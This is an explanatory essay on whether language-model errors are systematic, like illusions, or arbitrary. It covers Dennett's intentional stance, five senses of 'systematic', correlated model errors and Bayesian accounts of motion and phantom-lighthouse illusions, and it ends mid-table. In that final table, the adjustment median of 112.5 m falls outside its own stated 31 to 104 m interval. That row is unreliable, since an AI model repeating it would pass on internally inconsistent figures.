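# Whether language model failures are systematic, like perceptual illusions, or arbitrary

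## The question and the argument from human precedent

A perceptual illusion is a perception that differs from reality in a regular way and usually persists even when the viewer knows it is wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer than the other, and it still looks longer after the viewer has measured both.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make mistakes that can look rather similar. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model of that year, to decode messages in a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. One message should have decoded to "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", but GPT-4 answered "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users." The task requires no judgement, since each letter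 has exactly one decoding, and GPT-4 got most of the sentence right. It replaced "Annathon" with a more likely name, "Annabeth". The other substitution is odder, since "Prophetic Users" is hardly a more natural phrase than "Copyright Users". Across many such messages, GPT-4 did better when the hidden sentence was more probable in English.

Is the cipher error the same kind of failure as a perceptual illusion? Many psychologists trace illusions to inference that is usually correct. The cipher error might have a similar origin. It might instead be arbitrary, meaning that it either is random or has a cause unrelated to anything the system does well.

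Whether language model failures are systematic or arbitrary bears on whether we may describe the models as intentional agents, entities that act toward goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) reports two reasons for doubting that description. A model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts, and it may be no more than a "stochastic parrot", a term used by the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues for a program that strings words together by their probabilities without grasping what they mean. One reply to the first doubt is that people are unreliable too. They fall for illusions and make slips, which are errors in carrying out an intention or retrieving a word or fact by someone able to do it correctly, yet nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. The strength of this argument from human precedent depends on whether human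 and model failures are alike.

### Language models and Bayes' rule

A language model takes in and produces text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the model learns to predict the next token. It receives a stretch of text, mostly from the Internet, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that people understand this objective well because they defined it, although the models are otherwise hard to interpret. The model answers a question by repeating the prediction step, adding one token at a time. If the program draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same question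 can get different answers.

Developers then train the model further. They may use examples of instructions with good replies, people's ratings of the model's answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, its result is scored, and training strengthens whatever led to success. McCoy and colleagues analysed only next-token prediction because pretraining lasts much longer than later tuning, and they conjectured that it therefore does more to shape the model's basic nature. Developers have put far more into reinforcement learning since 2023, so the conjecture needs checking against newer models. Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, so experimenters can show them the same illusions they show people.

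Accounts of illusions and accounts of model errors both draw on Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising an opinion in the light of evidence. With H for a hypothesis and E for the evidence, it reads:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, P(H | E), is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. It equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the overall probability of the evidence.

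Suppose someone glimpses a coiled shape on a barstool in poor light. Let the prior probability of a snake be 1 in 1,000, and let the probability of such a glimpse be 0.9 if a snake is there and 0.01 if not (a belt might look like that). The posterior probability of a snake is then 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8 percent. That is some eighty times the prior, but "no snake" is still by far the better bet. A viewer who bets that way after such a glimpse will be right about eleven times in twelve and will miss a real snake the rest of the time. That mistake is an adaptive by-product, meaning that it comes from a strategy that gives good results in the conditions that shaped it.

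A Bayesian explanation of perception does not have to claim that the viewer performs the calculation. McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule only to describe the problem that a language model has to solve, and they explicitly decline to say that models compute a prior and a likelihood. Ku and colleagues add that a Bayesian analysis can be useful even for a system that only roughly approximates the ideal, because the system's departures from the ideal show where another explanation is needed.

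### Dennett's three stances

The rest of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies that someone playing against a chess computer might use to predict its next move.

The physical stance means predicting a machine's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but a chess computer has far too many variables for anyone to try it, and people mostly use the physical stance to explain breakdowns, such as a machine that won't respond because it isn't plugged in. The design stance means ignoring what the machine is made of and assuming that each part does its job. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance means treating the system as a rational agent. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981)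 lists the steps: one works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever furthers those wants in the light of those beliefs.

The intentional stance is the only practical way to predict the moves of a good chess program. On Dennett's account, even in 1971 the best programs had become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, and a human opponent did best to ask what the most rational move would be. The same strategy works for a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. We could also correctly predict that a lectern will stay where it is by assuming it wants to, but we would gain nothing, because we already knew it would stay.

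In 1971 Dennett thought that adopting the intentional stance towards a system committed one to very little. His definition did not imply that such a system really has beliefs, and he held that talking about a computer's beliefs leads to the same predictions as talking about its information store. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Writers on AI now divide along the same line. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature, and asks for independent support for any stronger claim. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) groups Dennett with Donald Davidson as an interpretationist, someone who thinks that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that make rational sense in light of them.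 *Can AI systems have free will?* offers a position in between, on which the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system is at least good evidence that the system has it.

If we know any two of a rational agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often predict the third. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that modelling language models in this way is often helpful. But the method is harder to apply to them than to people or animals, because less about them stays fixed. A change in the surrounding text easily changes what a model seems to believe, and merely describing a situation can lead it to play a role.

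### What an error does to the stances

Each stance except the physical one rests on an assumption that an error can prove false. Predictions from the design stance are reliable only if nothing has broken. Predictions from the intentional stance also require the design to be optimal, so a weakness in the design can make them wrong even when every part works as designed.

Dennett says that when someone does something unexpected, we first suppose that he did not hear, does not know English, or wants something other than we thought. We question his rationality only after that. Dennett also imagines a creature that follows modus ponens (from "if A then B" and "A", infer "B") on some subjects and not on others. We could credit it with a separate rule for each subject on which it reasons properly, rather than the general rule. But each new exception makes prediction more cumbersome, because the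 creature's beliefs, desires and actions no longer fit together as they should. Eventually we give up the assumption of rationality and predict the creature's behavior from its design.

GPT-4 with its cipher is close to that creature. An observer who assumes that it knows the rule and wants to apply it has to expect "Annathon", but knowing that its developers trained it to predict text is a reason to expect trouble with so rare a name. Likewise, once we know that a viewer of the illusion believes one line is longer, the intentional stance predicts very well which line he will pick as the longer one. But we have to study how vision works to learn that he will form this false belief with two equal lines in plain view. We therefore need the design stance to predict either failure, and any difference between the failures must lie in what that stance reveals about how each system works.

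Errors matter here because correct answers reveal little about a system's internal design. Dennett predicts that if we asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five; Martians who could talk to us would do about as well. The prediction doesn't assume any particular internal design, so its success doesn't confirm one. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) retells another of Dennett's examples, in which engineers build two robots to match a person called Mary. One robot, Ruth, has internal processes that copy Mary's. The other, Sally, produces the same actions by a different method. Mary's beliefs and desires are equally useful for predicting what any of the three will do, but if Sally's behaviour reveals her different design at all, it will be through delays and errors that don't match Mary's.

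We do not, however, stop calling someone a believer at the first mistake. Dennett says the intentional stance requires this tolerance, because at some point one has to stop testing a system's rationality and grant it beliefs. We still explain a mouse's actions by its beliefs after tricking it into doing something stupid. We are less tolerant when behaviour is less adaptable. When a duckling follows the first moving thing it sees, we say it "believes" that this is its mother, but we keep the quotation marks. In his later essay, Dennett adds that a false belief needs a special history, which may begin with an illusion or a failing memory but otherwise consists mainly of true beliefs. In his example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on a barstool is right that he is sitting in a bar, that the barstool is a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake on it.

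Stich thinks that Dennett gives up the intentional stance too early. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, not that he values a quarter at 23 cents or means to cheat. This is an everyday description of someone who has beliefs but reasons badly, and Stich finds it coherent. He treats people who fail the deceptively hard reasoning tasks of the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird in the same way. For Stich, the trouble begins with mistakes that we cannot imagine making ourselves. A factory worker who has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building when a red light flashes cannot excuse himself by saying that he saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We would look for a hidden motive, and if there were none, the ordinary notions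 of belief and desire would become harder to apply to him.

### The premises

Dennett and Stich supply much of the material for the argument from human precedent, but in these essays neither of them puts the argument together or applies it to language models. The argument is as follows.

1. People err in known and patterned ways, among them illusions and slips.
2. We nevertheless go on describing people as believing, wanting and reasoning.
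3. What entitles us to go on is that processes which mostly work explain these errors.
4. Processes which mostly work explain the errors of language models in the same way.
5. So the errors of language models do not defeat descriptions of the models as believing, wanting and reasoning.

The first premise comes from experimental psychology. Stich (1985) discusses studies that appear to show that people systematically depart from standards of rationality. He defends the psychologists against philosophers who hold that no experiment could demonstrate human irrationality. The second premise describes the practice Stich follows at the lemonade stand.

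In its third premise, the argument moves from what we do to what justifies it. Dennett comes closest to this premise when he holds that natural selection gives us reason to expect creatures to respond appropriately to the more common events in their surroundings, and therefore to expect most of their beliefs to be true. The premise is somewhat stronger, because it requires a mistake to come from the same process that usually succeeds, as the losing bet against the snake does. It isn't enough for the person who makes the mistake to be right about most other things.

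*Embers of Autoregression* is the main source for the fourth premise. McCoy and colleagues compare the failures of language models with the human taste for fatty food, which helped people where such food was scarce and harms them where it is plentiful. Similarly, a bias toward probable text helps a system whose task is to predict text, but causes errors when someone gives it a cipher. However, they draw a different conclusion from the comparison, which is that we should stop evaluating language models as if they were humans and treat them as a distinct type of system, shaped by its own pressures.

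This conclusion only removes an objection. Someone who wants to say that a language model believes something still needs a positive reason, such as the success of predictions from the intentional stance. If there is such a reason, then on Dennett's 1971 view the model's errors don't make talk of its beliefs less useful, while on his 1981 view they don't rule out that the model really is a believer.

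## What makes an error systematic or arbitrary

The first premise of the argument from human precedent is that human errors have a pattern. The third premise is about where those errors come from. Writers use "systematic" for both, and for a few other things, so two people can agree that an error is systematic and still disagree about what that implies.

The most settled definition comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's vocabulary, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" in repeated measurements. Random error is the part that varies unpredictably, and the two add up to the whole error. The argument needs a finer division, because this definition combines two senses of "systematic", repeatable and lawful, and allows any cause, known or unknown.

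### Five senses

An error is *repeatable* if the same input produces the same error. To test a person, we would ask the question again once she had time to forget her answer. With a model, we can ask the same question in many fresh conversations and count how often the same wrong answer returns. Answers in words can't be averaged like lengths, but the glossary of IUPAC, the international chemistry union, defines *systematic examination error* for results that are categories. In its example, the right answer is B. One set of 29 examinations yields B eight times, C nine times, D eight times and E four times, and a second set yields B sixteen times, C nine times and E four times. C and E are the systematic errors because they appear in both sets, while D appears only in the first, where it is as common as the right answer.

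How alike must two inputs be to count as the same? Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven current models for probabilities, using three wordings for some of the questions. Each model estimated the probability of a claim directly. In separate conversations, it also supplied the figures from which anyone can calculate that probability, such as how likely a news source is to be careful and how likely the claim is in either case. Potash modelled the gap r between the direct and the calculated answer, for question i in wording k, as

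r_ik = μ_i + e_ik

Here μ_i is the part of the gap that remains across wordings, and e_ik is the noise that rewording adds. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, roughly six percentage points for probabilities near 50 percent, and their answers varied about equally with wording. But the part that remained across wordings was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM (in log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent), and GLM's could have been zero. Averaging answers across several wordings would therefore remove most of GLM's inconsistency but leave much of Gemini's, although the uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap.

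Rewording can also change the question. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised a problem in which people read that Linda is a bright philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Eighty-five percent of the undergraduates they asked judged it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which can't be true if "probable" has its mathematical meaning. Gigerenzer (2005), in *I Think, Therefore I Err*, reports that the error largely disappears when the experimenter asks how many of a hundred such people are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. He thinks most people took "probable" to mean something like "plausible". If so, the two versions were different questions, and the change in answers doesn't show that people are inconsistent.

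An error is *lawful* if its size, its frequency, or the particular wrong answer varies with a factor we can measure. To test this, we change that factor, keep everything else fixed, and predict the result on items we didn't use to find the law. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, we could alter the arrowheads and ask a viewer to adjust one line until the two look equal. For GPT-4's errors on the cipher, the factor was the probability of the hidden sentence.

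Errors can repeat without following a general rule. Potash found that, in the models with a lasting inconsistency, the gap mostly differed from question to question and had little common direction. If a model always errs upwards on one question and always downwards on another, its errors repeat, but we still don't know what separates the two questions.

An error is *shared* if different individuals or different models make it. Overall agreement is a poor test of this, because two accurate models agree mostly by both being right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore considered only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, pairs chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options.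 More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong option can be more plausible than the others, and a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models appear to share an error.

Forecasts can be used to run the same test on people and models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures the correlation between forecasters' errors, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. On 568 questions, it finds an average correlation of 0.77 for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. However, the human range comes from earlier research. A fair comparison would put the same questions to both groups, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

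Even a perceptual illusion may affect some people more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes evidence that Western adults are more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion than adults elsewhere, and that hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari Desert are nearly immune to it.

An error is *persistent* if it survives knowing better. The philosopher Jerry Fodor explained the persistence of illusions by what he called informational encapsulation, meaning that perception cannot draw on everything the viewer knows. A viewer who still sees the illusion can simply tell us that he knows better. With a model we first have to establish that it does know better. We could check in a separate conversation that it states the relevant rule correctly, or put the rule into the prompt, and then set it a new problem of the same type. The problem has to be new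 because a model that has been told the answer to an old one can simply copy it. (Potash calls an inconsistency "persistent" when it remains across wordings, which is repeatability in the present sense.)

Finally, an error can be an *adaptive by-product*, like missing the snake on the barstool by assuming the likelier explanation. Gigerenzer asks whether a person is better off making the error. A three-year-old who says "I gived" is better off, because irregular verbs are rare and a child who used only the forms she had heard would learn very slowly. A student who adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5 gains nothing from the error.

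A bias can leave someone better off without making them right more often. *Adaptive Rationality* (Haselton, Bryant and colleagues, 2009) sorts human biases into three groups, one of which is error management effects, or biases towards the less harmful of two mistakes. For example, someone who jumps back from every glimpse of what might be a snake will usually be wrong, but may still be wise to jump.

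In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett imagine a computer that solves physics problems using Newton's laws. It gives the right answer for an apple falling from a tree. When asked for the mass of an apple approaching the speed of light, it runs smoothly but gives the wrong answer, because Newton's laws don't work at that speed. If a glitch had made it get the falling apple wrong, the error would not have come from the method. McKay and Dennett reserve the term "adaptive misbelief" for a false belief that itself benefits the believer, which is rarer than a false belief that is a by-product of a beneficial process.

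To test whether an error is a by-product of a useful strategy, we have to identify the strategy, weaken it, and see whether the error shrinks while ordinary performance gets worse. Researchers can do this with a small language model by retraining it on altered text. They can't raise a person twice, so they have to compare people who grew up in different surroundings, or measure the surroundings and calculate how well the strategy would work there.

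Whether a system's errors are systematic is a separate question from whether it has what Fodor and Pylyshyn, in their classic *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, called "systematicity". They meant the ability to recombine known parts, so that anyone who can think that John saw Mary can also think that Mary saw John. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, argue that neural networks have yet to explain that ability, but having or lacking it does not determine whether a system errs in any of the five ways.

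### A ruler, a guesser and a scale

Suppose a factory prints rulers with the centimetre marks only 9.8 millimetres apart. A 49-centimetre shelf then measures 50 centimetres every time. The error is repeatable, and it is lawful because it grows in proportion to the length. Every ruler from the same printing plate shares it. It is also persistent, in so far as a ruler's error can be, since a carpenter who learns of the misprint still reads 50 and has to correct the figure in his head. But it isn't a by-product of measuring well, because correct marks would improve the ruler without making it worse in any other way.

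Short-sightedness is a similar human error. It blurs distant objects in a regular way, knowing about it doesn't sharpen them, and in some Asian populations 70 to 90 percent of people have it. But McKay and Dennett class it as a breakdown. They contrast it with the straight stick that looks bent in water, which people misperceive even when their visual systems work properly.

Shared errors are also weak evidence that a strategy is any good, since copies of the ruler agree only because they came from one plate. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same developer or underlying architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer also gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, but such close agreement raises the suspicion of a common source.

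Suppose a program answers multiple-choice questions by drawing pseudo-random numbers, which a formula produces from a starting value called the seed. If we restart the program with the same seed, it makes exactly the same mistakes, even though nothing about the questions explains why it chose those wrong answers. A different seed gives different mistakes. Programs that run language models can also use pseudo-random draws to pick each token, so anyone testing a model for repeatability should vary the seed, because errors that repeat under one seed may be due only to that seed.

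An error can be predictable in one respect and random in another. Suppose a scale's readings scatter evenly around the true weight, with a typical error of 1 percent. The error will be around one gram for a 100-gram load and ten grams for a kilogram, but nobody can predict whether the next reading will be too high or too low. The average of a hundred readings will typically be ten times closer to the truth than a single reading. Statisticians call the part of an error that averaging removes "variance" and the part that remains "bias".

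The law for GPT-4's cipher errors likewise predicts how often they occur, but not which wrong word will appear. Of the two substitutions in the decoded message, only "Annabeth" suggests that the choice of wrong word might also follow a law.

An error that is an adaptive by-product can still lack the other properties. The child's "I gived" doesn't persist, and Gigerenzer distinguishes such guesses, which people make in order to have them corrected, from the bets that produce visual illusions, which are almost impossible to correct. He also counts random copying errors in genes as useful, because evolution needs them.

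### Random errors and accidental ones

Some arbitrary errors are random, like the direction of the scale's next error. Others are accidental, like the misprint and the computer glitch, which have definite causes, but those causes don't help the system do anything well. Accidental errors are easy to mistake for adaptive by-products because they can meet the criteria for all four other senses. An error with an unknown cause may turn out to be either accidental or a by-product, so not knowing the cause is no reason to call it arbitrary. The eye's blind spot is harder to classify because it follows from how the eye is built.

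Whether an error counts as a malfunction also depends on what the system is for. McKay and Dennett point out that if the designer of the Newtonian program meant it to solve every physics problem, its failure with the fast apple is a design flaw, even if the program ran smoothly. Similarly, a language model's error could be a by-product of predicting text well and still be a defect in an assistant that its developers meant to be accurate.

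### Which senses the argument needs

The argument from human precedent appears to need two of the five senses of "systematic". Its first premise requires human errors to be lawful, at least in how often they occur. Its third and fourth require the errors of people and models to be adaptive by-products. The errors need not persist, because a man who calls his daughter by her sister's name usually corrects himself at once. They need not repeat either, since he may get the name right next time. Nor do they have to be shared, because we still describe someone as having beliefs when his mistakes are peculiar to him.

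Evidence that model errors are repeatable, shared or persistent therefore supports the argument only if it helps show that the errors are by-products. Evidence that they are lawful is more useful, because a strategy that works under some conditions should fail predictably under others. But the ruler's error is lawful too, so the fourth premise also needs evidence that the errors come from something the model does well.

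Short sight poses some difficulty for the third premise, because it is a breakdown and yet nobody doubts that short-sighted people have beliefs. A defender of the argument could reply that the fault is in the eye and that the person reasons well from a blurred image. This seems right, but it weakens the premise, since it implies that people can make some accidental errors and still have beliefs, so long as most of their other processes work. The same could be true of a model. But if most of its errors were like the ruler's, the comparison with illusions would not excuse them.

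| Sense | Test on a person | Test on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable: the same input brings the same error | Ask again after a delay, in words with the same meaning | Ask in many fresh conversations, varying the seed and the wording |
| Lawful: the error varies with a measurable factor | Change the factor and predict the errors on new items | Do the same, for instance with the probability of the correct text |
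| Shared: different individuals or models make it | Compare wrong answers across people of different backgrounds | Compare wrong answers across models of separate origin, against chance |
| Persistent: it survives knowing better | Explain the error or let the person measure, then test again | Confirm or supply the relevant knowledge, then set a new problem |
| Adaptive by-product: it comes from a strategy that works in the conditions that shaped it | Compare people from different surroundings, or calculate how well the strategy does there | Weaken the strategy and see whether the error shrinks and ordinary performance falls |

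## Illusions as Bayesian best guesses

The argument from human precedent relies on explaining human errors as products of processes that mostly work, and the most exact explanations of this kind concern visual illusions. In the nineteenth century, the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that what we see is our best guess about the world, given the evidence of our senses and past experience. Bayesian theories of perception make this idea quantitative, so researchers can calculate the best guess in a given situation and compare it with what people see.

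### Why vision has to guess

The eye projects a three-dimensional world onto a flat retina, so many different scenes produce the same image. On a dark night, a small lamp nearby and a large one far away can look identical. Sharper eyesight would not remove this ambiguity. *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of paired patterns of random dots, one for each eye, in which people see shapes in depth. Infinitely many arrangements in space could have produced the same dots, even if the images contain no noise.

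Motion is ambiguous too. When a long diagonal edge moves behind a small round hole, a viewer can see only the part of its motion at right angles to the edge, because sliding the edge along its own length changes nothing in the hole. An edge moving right and an edge moving down at the same speed can therefore look alike. Vision scientists call this the aperture problem. It arises all the time because the brain first measures motion in small patches of the image and then has to combine those measurements into one motion.

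### The Bayesian observer

A Bayesian observer is an idealised calculation that theorists compare with real viewers. It applies Bayes' rule to every possible state of the world, such as every speed an object might have, using the eye's latest measurement as evidence. The resulting posterior covers many speeds, but a viewer sees only one, so the calculation also needs a rule for choosing. One common rule takes the mean of the posterior, which minimises the average squared error. Another takes the most probable value.

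The arithmetic is simplest when the prior and the noise are both Gaussian, that is, bell-shaped. Suppose that objects move left or right across the view with speeds centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 5, so that about two thirds of them move more slowly than 5 in either direction. The eye measures a speed m, with noise of standard deviation σ. The posterior is then Gaussian as well. Its average and its most probable value coincide, so both rules give the same answer:

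estimate = m × 5² / (5² + σ²)

Let the measurement be 10. If the noise is 2, the estimate is 10 × 25/29, or about 8.6. If the noise is 5, it is 10 × 25/50, or 5.0. The measurement and the prior are the same in both cases, but the less reliable measurement gets less weight. A faint pattern gives the eye less to go on than a bold one, so a Bayesian observer sees the faint pattern as moving more slowly. (With a strong enough prior, even fairly good evidence can lose, as in the hollow-mask illusion, where the inside of a mask looks like a face bulging outwards.)

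If speeds in the world follow the prior, this bias makes an observer more accurate on average. Someone who simply believed the noisier measurements would have a typical error of 5, while the Bayesian observer's would be about 3.5. With noise of 2 the observer gains very little, because the measurements are already good. The bias makes the observer less accurate about fast objects. When something faint is moving at 10, the Bayesian observer's estimates average 5 and the typical error is about 5.6, compared with 5 for someone who believes the measurements. But fewer than one object in twenty moves that fast, so the illusion of slowness is an adaptive by-product, provided that the prior matches the world.

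The same weighting applies when two senses disagree. A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the dummy's mouth because people normally locate things more precisely by sight than by hearing. *Optimality and Limitations of Audio-Visual Integration for Cognitive Systems* (Boyce, Lindsay and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Alais and Burr that blurred the visual stimulus to make it less reliable. With moderate blur, people perceived an average position between the sight and the sound. With extreme blur, the illusion reversed, and people perceived the visual stimulus where the sound was. Weighting each sense by its reliability predicts this reversal, which a fixed rule that vision dominates could not explain.

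### A prior for slow motion

The worked example simplifies a model from *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002). Its two main assumptions are that local measurements of motion are noisy and that slow motions are more common than fast ones. Both the noise and the prior are Gaussian, and the prior is centred on zero velocity.

One of their test cases was a rhombus moving horizontally. People see a narrow rhombus move horizontally when it stands out clearly from the background, but diagonally when it is faint. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally either way. Earlier theorists had proposed several rules for combining the motions of the edges. One rule picks the only velocity that fits every edge, which is correct here, and another averages the motions at right angles to the edges, which gives the diagonal. Each rule fits some of what people see, but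 nobody had a principled reason why the visual system should switch between them.

The Bayesian model needs no switch to explain why narrow and fat rhombuses can appear to move differently. The four sides of a narrow rhombus run in nearly the same direction, so they constrain its motion only weakly, and a slow diagonal motion fits them almost as well as the faster horizontal one. If the shape is faint, the prior for slow motion shifts the estimate towards the diagonal. The sides of a fat rhombus differ more in direction, so they constrain the motion more and the prior has less effect.

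Weiss and colleagues found that the same equation reproduced the patterns in published experiments on several other illusions. Faint gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) seem to move more slowly than bold ones, which may partly explain why drivers speed up in fog. A plaid made of two overlapping moving gratings seems to drift towards the direction of the bolder one. The angle between the gratings and their relative speeds also change the plaid's apparent direction. People also misjudge the direction of faint moving lines, even when they can see the ends of the lines.

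The researchers could fit the model to the data by adjusting only one number, the ratio of the measurement noise to the spread of the prior, which they set by hand for each experiment. In the rhombus experiment, they varied this ratio a hundredfold without changing the qualitative predictions. No setting would make the model predict that people judge a narrow rhombus more accurately than a fat one, or a faint one more accurately than a bold one, so either result would have counted against the model. The model fitted the data less well on exactly how the apparent speed of a grating depends on its contrast, the difference between its light and dark stripes. Other researchers got a closer fit by measuring how strong each contrast looked to each subject and using those measurements in the model.

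The prior was an assumption. Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for it and suggested estimating it from the motions people encounter.

### A rival explanation from contrast

Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, tested whether the illusions depend on having seen mostly slow motion. They trained a small neural network, MotionNet, to classify the speed and direction of moving patches of photographs. They controlled everything the network saw, and showed it eight speeds equally often. If the illusions came from seeing mostly slow motion, MotionNet should not have had them. But it underestimated the speed of faint gratings, and it misjudged the direction of a narrow, faint rhombus in the same way people do.

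The researchers traced the bias to a property of ordinary images. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to be similarly bright, because they often belong to the same object. A slow-moving patch therefore changes little from one frame to the next, while a fast one crosses more varied parts of the scene. Across 5,000 sequences, faster motion went with higher contrast, measured over space and time together, although the correlation was only 0.19. MotionNet had learned this link. The network multiplies its input by some learned numbers and adds others, which stay the same whatever the input. When contrast falls, the multiplied part shrinks, so the added constants, which favoured slow speeds, have more effect on the result.

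Rideaux and Welchman then retrained the network on altered images. When they reversed the link between speed and contrast, so that slow sequences had more contrast than fast ones, the new network judged faint patterns to be faster. When they kept the original link but made either slow or fast speeds twice as common as the other, both resulting networks still judged faint patterns to be slower. This is close to the kind of intervention needed to identify an adaptive by-product. The results show that contrast drove the bias in MotionNet, but people may have acquired the same bias in another way.

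To find out, they asked eight people which of two gratings was moving faster. Some test gratings were fainter than the reference. Others had the same contrast as the reference, but their speed jittered from frame to frame around an unchanged average. A general prior for slow motion should make both kinds look slower, because both make speed harder to judge. The faint gratings did look slower, but the jittery ones showed no significant bias. The prior should have had more influence on the jittery gratings, because people's judgements of them were more variable.

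With only eight people, the experiment could have missed a small bias in the jittery condition. A defender of the slow-motion prior could also question whether jitter is the right kind of uncertainty. Jitter makes the average speed harder to report, but the eye may still measure each moment's speed quite well, in which case the prior would have little effect. Still, unlike the slow-motion model's earlier successes, the experiment separates two explanations that predict the same thing for faint patterns.

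Rideaux and Welchman argue that their finding is compatible with Bayesian accounts, because what MotionNet learned about images can count as a prior. In their view, earlier models had the wrong prior. Expecting slow speeds and using the link with contrast would both help a viewer judge ordinary motion, so the illusion is a by-product of something useful on either explanation. But a Bayesian model can fit a wide range of illusions and still be wrong about the regularity behind them, which is a good reason to measure the prior instead of assuming it.

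### The phantom lighthouse

Kemp, Xu and Cropper (2026) used a measured prior in *A Bayesian Account of the Phantom Lighthouse Illusion*. Someone who stands at night with her back to a lighthouse may see the beams sweep overhead and seem to come from a second lighthouse far in front of her. Visitors to Lady Elliot Island in Australia regularly ask staff about lighthouses that don't exist. In Kemp's experience, the real and imagined sources can be tens of kilometres apart.

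The prior came from laser scans of 76 outdoor scenes, including forests, wetlands, shopping districts and residential streets. Yang and Purves had earlier built a similar prior with a laser range-finder. The scans show how far away the nearest surface tends to be at each angle from eye level up to 60 degrees above it. The average distance is greatest straight ahead and falls steadily as one looks up. The researchers assumed that a viewer in the dark gets no useful evidence about how far away a point on the beam is, so the likelihood is flat and the posterior is the same as the prior. They took the posterior average as the perceived distance. The theory therefore implies that a viewer sees each point on the beam at the average distance for its angle, which is far too close for the remote parts.

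One consequence is that a horizontal beam should seem to bend down towards the ground, as people have long reported. Explaining the phantom takes another step. The real beam turns about the lighthouse, so its far end moves much faster than its near end. Kemp and colleagues propose that viewers take whichever end seems slower to be the source. The far end sweeps round at nearly the same angle per second wherever the viewer stands, and because it seems much too close to her, it also seems much too slow. The near end passes over her faster the farther she stands from the lighthouse. At some distance, the far end must start to look slower than the near end, and the source should seem to jump from behind her to in front.

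For a lighthouse 30 metres high, the calculation predicts that the illusion should begin at 67 metres. An older explanation attributes the illusion to perspective, because the images of successive beams converge towards the horizon. It predicts that the phantom should appear as soon as the viewer is even slightly in front of the lighthouse. Earlier observers had reported the illusion only at 1 and 4 kilometres, much farther away than 67 metres.

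The prior has no free parameters, meaning numbers the researchers could adjust to match what people saw, but they still had to make other choices. Replacing the flat likelihood with one that includes noisy information about distance moves the onset from 67 metres to 120. A different rule for choosing the percept gives 54 metres, and assuming that the beam is visible for 10 kilometres instead of 2.5 changes the answer only to 65. These assumptions are reasonable but optional, and they affect the exact figure but not the existence of a critical distance somewhere around 100 metres.

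Thirty-one students took part in the experiment using virtual-reality headsets. In darkness, they saw a lighthouse beam sweep overhead from a point 30 metres up. The beam was a narrow white cylinder, lit by a spotlight so that its source stayed hidden. In the staircase method, participants said on each trial whether the source was in front of or behind them. Each answer moved them nearer to the lighthouse or farther away, until the trials closed in on the distance where their answers changed. In the adjustment method, participants set the distance themselves and stopped when the beam seemed to sweep horizontally over their heads, which is a slightly different judgement. The researchers trusted the staircase more and ran it first, because only its instructions mentioned the source.

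After excluding one participant for unusually long response times, Kemp and colleagues found a median onset of 75 metres with the staircase and 112.5 metres with adjustment. They calculated 95 percent credible intervals, ranges that contain the true value with 95 percent probability if the statistical model is right.

| Method | Median onset | 95 percent credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 75 m | 51 to 95 m |
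| Adjustment, all responses | 112.5 m | 31 to 104 m |
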